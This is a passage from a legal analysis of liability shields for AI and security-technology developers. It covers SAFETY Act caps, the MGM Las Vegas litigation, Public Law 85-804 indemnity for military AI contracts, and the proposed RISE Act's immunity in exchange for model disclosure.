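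The developer owes a quarter of the $60 million for pain and suffering, or $15 million. If state law lets victims collect all of their financial losses from any company partly to blame, the developer also owes the full $120 million. Subtracting the $30 million from the victims' insurers leaves $105 million. The cap cuts that to $50 million, and the other $55 million goes unpaid.

The table compares this result with two alternatives. Its first row assumes that, without the act, state law would let victims collect all their losses from the developer.

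| Status of the model | Developer and its insurer pay | Victims' losses that nobody covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Up to $180 million | None, if the developer can pay |
| Designated | $50 million | $100 million |
| Certified | Nothing, if the presumption holds | $150 million |

If DHS is right that victims can sue only the seller, they could not recover the difference from the stadium. The act still lets them sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have the money.

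### The Las Vegas claims

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on the crowd at a music festival. In July 2018, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the concert venue, sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal judges to declare that it owed them nothing, as MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) reported. These victims had threatened to sue MGM or had brought cases that were no longer active.

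MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation, a security company with SAFETY Act approval, to work at the concert, but had not sold any anti-terrorism technology itself. According to CLM, an insurance-claims organization, MGM argued that because victims could sue only the seller of the security service, they could not sue the company that bought it. The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting* estimated that a win for MGM would have eliminated about 2,500 potential claims.

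In ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, lawyer Brian Finch called the case the act's first test, 15 years after its passage, and thought MGM was reading the law far too broadly. DHS's regulations support MGM's position that victims can't sue a customer, but only for claims over how the approved technology performed. A claim that the hotel itself was careless has little to do with how the concert's guards performed.

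MGM's bigger problem was whether the shooting counted as terrorism. The statute does not require a political motive, so a mass shooting could fit its definition. But an attack counts only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that it does, and the Secretary had not done so. A lawyer named Locaria, quoted by Venable (2018), would have sought that determination first and then asked the courts to dismiss the victims' suits. He wondered whether judges would think they had the authority to decide the matter themselves.

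No court appears to have answered that question or decided whether the act protects a customer. A developer with an approved product therefore can't be sure of its protection until an official classifies the attack.

### AI approvals and military uses

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved more than 1,000 technologies, according to Dedrone's *United States SAFETY Act Program Fundamentals*. The department's *Approved Technologies* list even includes unarmed airport guards. It is unclear whether DHS has approved a product built mainly around an AI model. The closest known example is from Dedrone itself, which in April 2024 became the first counter-drone company to receive a designation under the act. The act covers software, and nothing in it excludes AI.

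Updates to a model would complicate this protection. An earlier version of the regulations ended protection automatically if the seller made a significant change to the product without approval. Companies objected that a victim's lawyer could later describe almost any routine change as significant. Under the 2006 version, protection no longer ends automatically, but a seller must still notify DHS of a change that takes the product outside its approval. If DHS had approved the stadium's model with a filter that sends uncertain sightings to a guard, the developer would probably have to report switching that filter off.

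Most military uses fall outside the SAFETY Act because it generally applies only to harm in the United States, with an exception for American airlines and ships. A model that helps choose targets in another country would get no protection. Many military models also lack the anti-terrorism purpose the act requires.

The SAFETY Act might cover a model that guards a base in Virginia, but only for claims arising from a terrorist attack. If the model mistakes a plumber's van for a threat and nobody has attacked the base, a bystander injured by the van can sue as if the act did not exist. The act therefore offers little protection from liability for false alarms, which are one of the main dangers of removing a safeguard from such a system.

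### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

Unlike the SAFETY Act, Public Law 85-804 leaves the victim's claim intact and makes the government pay. Hercules and Thompson lost their claim for government repayment over Agent Orange partly because laws like this one gave officials an explicit way to promise it.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, sets out the procedure in *Subpart 50.1*. A contractor must define the dangerous risk, explain how the work exposes it to that risk, and list its insurance, including exclusions. A contracting officer can reject the request but cannot grant it. To recommend approval, the officer must send up statements that:

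1. indemnity would help the national defense;
2. the work involves unusually hazardous or nuclear risks that could cost more than the financial protection reasonably available; and
3. the contractor is following the government's safety requirements.

Only the head of the agency, such as the Secretary of the Navy, can approve the request. The definition of the risk then goes into the contract. Unlike most commitments under the law, an indemnity can exceed the money Congress has appropriated.

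Suppose the Navy wants an AI model to steer unmanned tugboats past a gas terminal in Texas. The developer can buy only $200 million of insurance, and an explosion could cost far more. The Secretary agrees to indemnify the developer if the model causes a collision with the terminal. A tug hits the terminal, and the neighbors win $900 million. The insurer pays $200 million and the Navy pays $700 million. Under a cap like the SAFETY Act's, the neighbors would have received only the insurer's $200 million.

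This promise covers only the risk as defined, so the Navy would owe the developer nothing under it if the same model leaked sailors' medical records. If the Navy later wanted to disable a filter that stops a tug when its sensors disagree, the developer should first check that the definition covers the model without the filter.

SamSearch's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* notes that the standard clause excludes willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials. An engineer's ordinary carelessness would apparently not cancel the indemnity.

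If DHS has designated a technology under the SAFETY Act, or could do so, agencies must consider the Act before they offer indemnity. The Secretary of Defense can still grant indemnity if it is necessary for timely and effective military or intelligence work. The Pentagon's rule on *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* refers to a separate power to indemnify research contractors, and that power might suit experimental AI work better.

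No AI contract is publicly known to include indemnity under Public Law 85-804. The best evidence is more than 400 pages of Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which a lawsuit forced the government to release. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements without mentioning an indemnity, but one could still exist because the government heavily redacted many of the pages.

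The Pentagon proposed that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer first confirmed that the phrase was in the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI and the Pentagon now describe the document containing the phrase as a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. Neither side has released the full final agreement. A developer that accepted such a clause might want an indemnity, because it would take on the risk of fewer refusals and would have a weak government contractor defense without an order naming a particular safeguard.

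### Are military contractors already indemnified?

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, a Lawfare article (Crootof, 2026), asserts in passing that military contractors "are indemnified from product liability". This is wrong as a general statement of law. The head of an agency must sign an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, and it covers only the risks that the contract defines. A contractor without one can end up paying, as 3M did over its earplugs and General Dynamics over the *Grayback*.

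*Risk Mitigation Approaches for Government Contractors*, a guide by Dover and McGovern, lists Public Law 85-804, research indemnities, the SAFETY Act and the government contractor defense as separate protections. Contractors would have little need for such a list if they all had a general indemnity.

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, adds that taxpayers, American troops and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects. That is often true, but for troops and civilians it is a result of immunity rather than indemnity. An injured person can still win a case against an indemnified contractor, with taxpayers covering the bill, but may get nothing if the contractor is immune.

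The correction doesn't undermine her larger argument. She thinks Anthropic's warning that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is credible because contractors have little reason to play down what their products can do. This is plausible, since contractors often escape liability. She also favors new ways to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, which would help people whom neither the SAFETY Act nor an indemnity covers.

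### Protection in return for disclosure

Some proposals would protect AI developers without requiring a link to terrorism or defense. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from liability for errors its model makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client.

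In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. It would also have to tell professionals how the model is known to fail. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

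The bill would rarely help developers of military models. An Army surgeon might count as a licensed professional serving a client, but an officer choosing targets would not. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, so a model with classified instructions could not qualify.

Other proposals set stricter or looser conditions for relief. PYMNTS contrasts the bill with a 2025 budget bill's moratorium on state AI laws, which did not make relief depend on this kind of disclosure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that meet safety standards. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over misuse by their customers.

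The main objection to these protections is that a company has less reason to prevent harm it does not have to pay for. Suppose $3 million of testing would prevent $8 million of harm from wrong drug doses. A developer that expects to pay for the harm saves $5 million by testing, while an immune developer saves $3 million by skipping the tests, unless it would lose customers. The government accepts this objection in its rules, which forbid officials to use Public Law 85-804 in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity".

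Supporters of the RISE Act can reply that doctors and engineers would remain liable, so they would demand better models and use the published information to choose among them. This argument holds for failures the developer has already found. But like the warning element in *Boyle*, the duty to report a new failure gives a developer little reason to look for others. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which helps only if the peers test thoroughly. SAFETY Act certification addresses it better, because the seller must analyze the hazards and DHS must review the design before any protection begins.

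Lawmakers could also make developers pay part of each claim. Under Public Law 85-804, an agency head can require a contractor to maintain its own insurance or other financial protection before the government pays. A version of the RISE Act that made developers pay the first $10 million of each claim would preserve much of the incentive to test, since the developer in the drug-dose example would still save money by testing.
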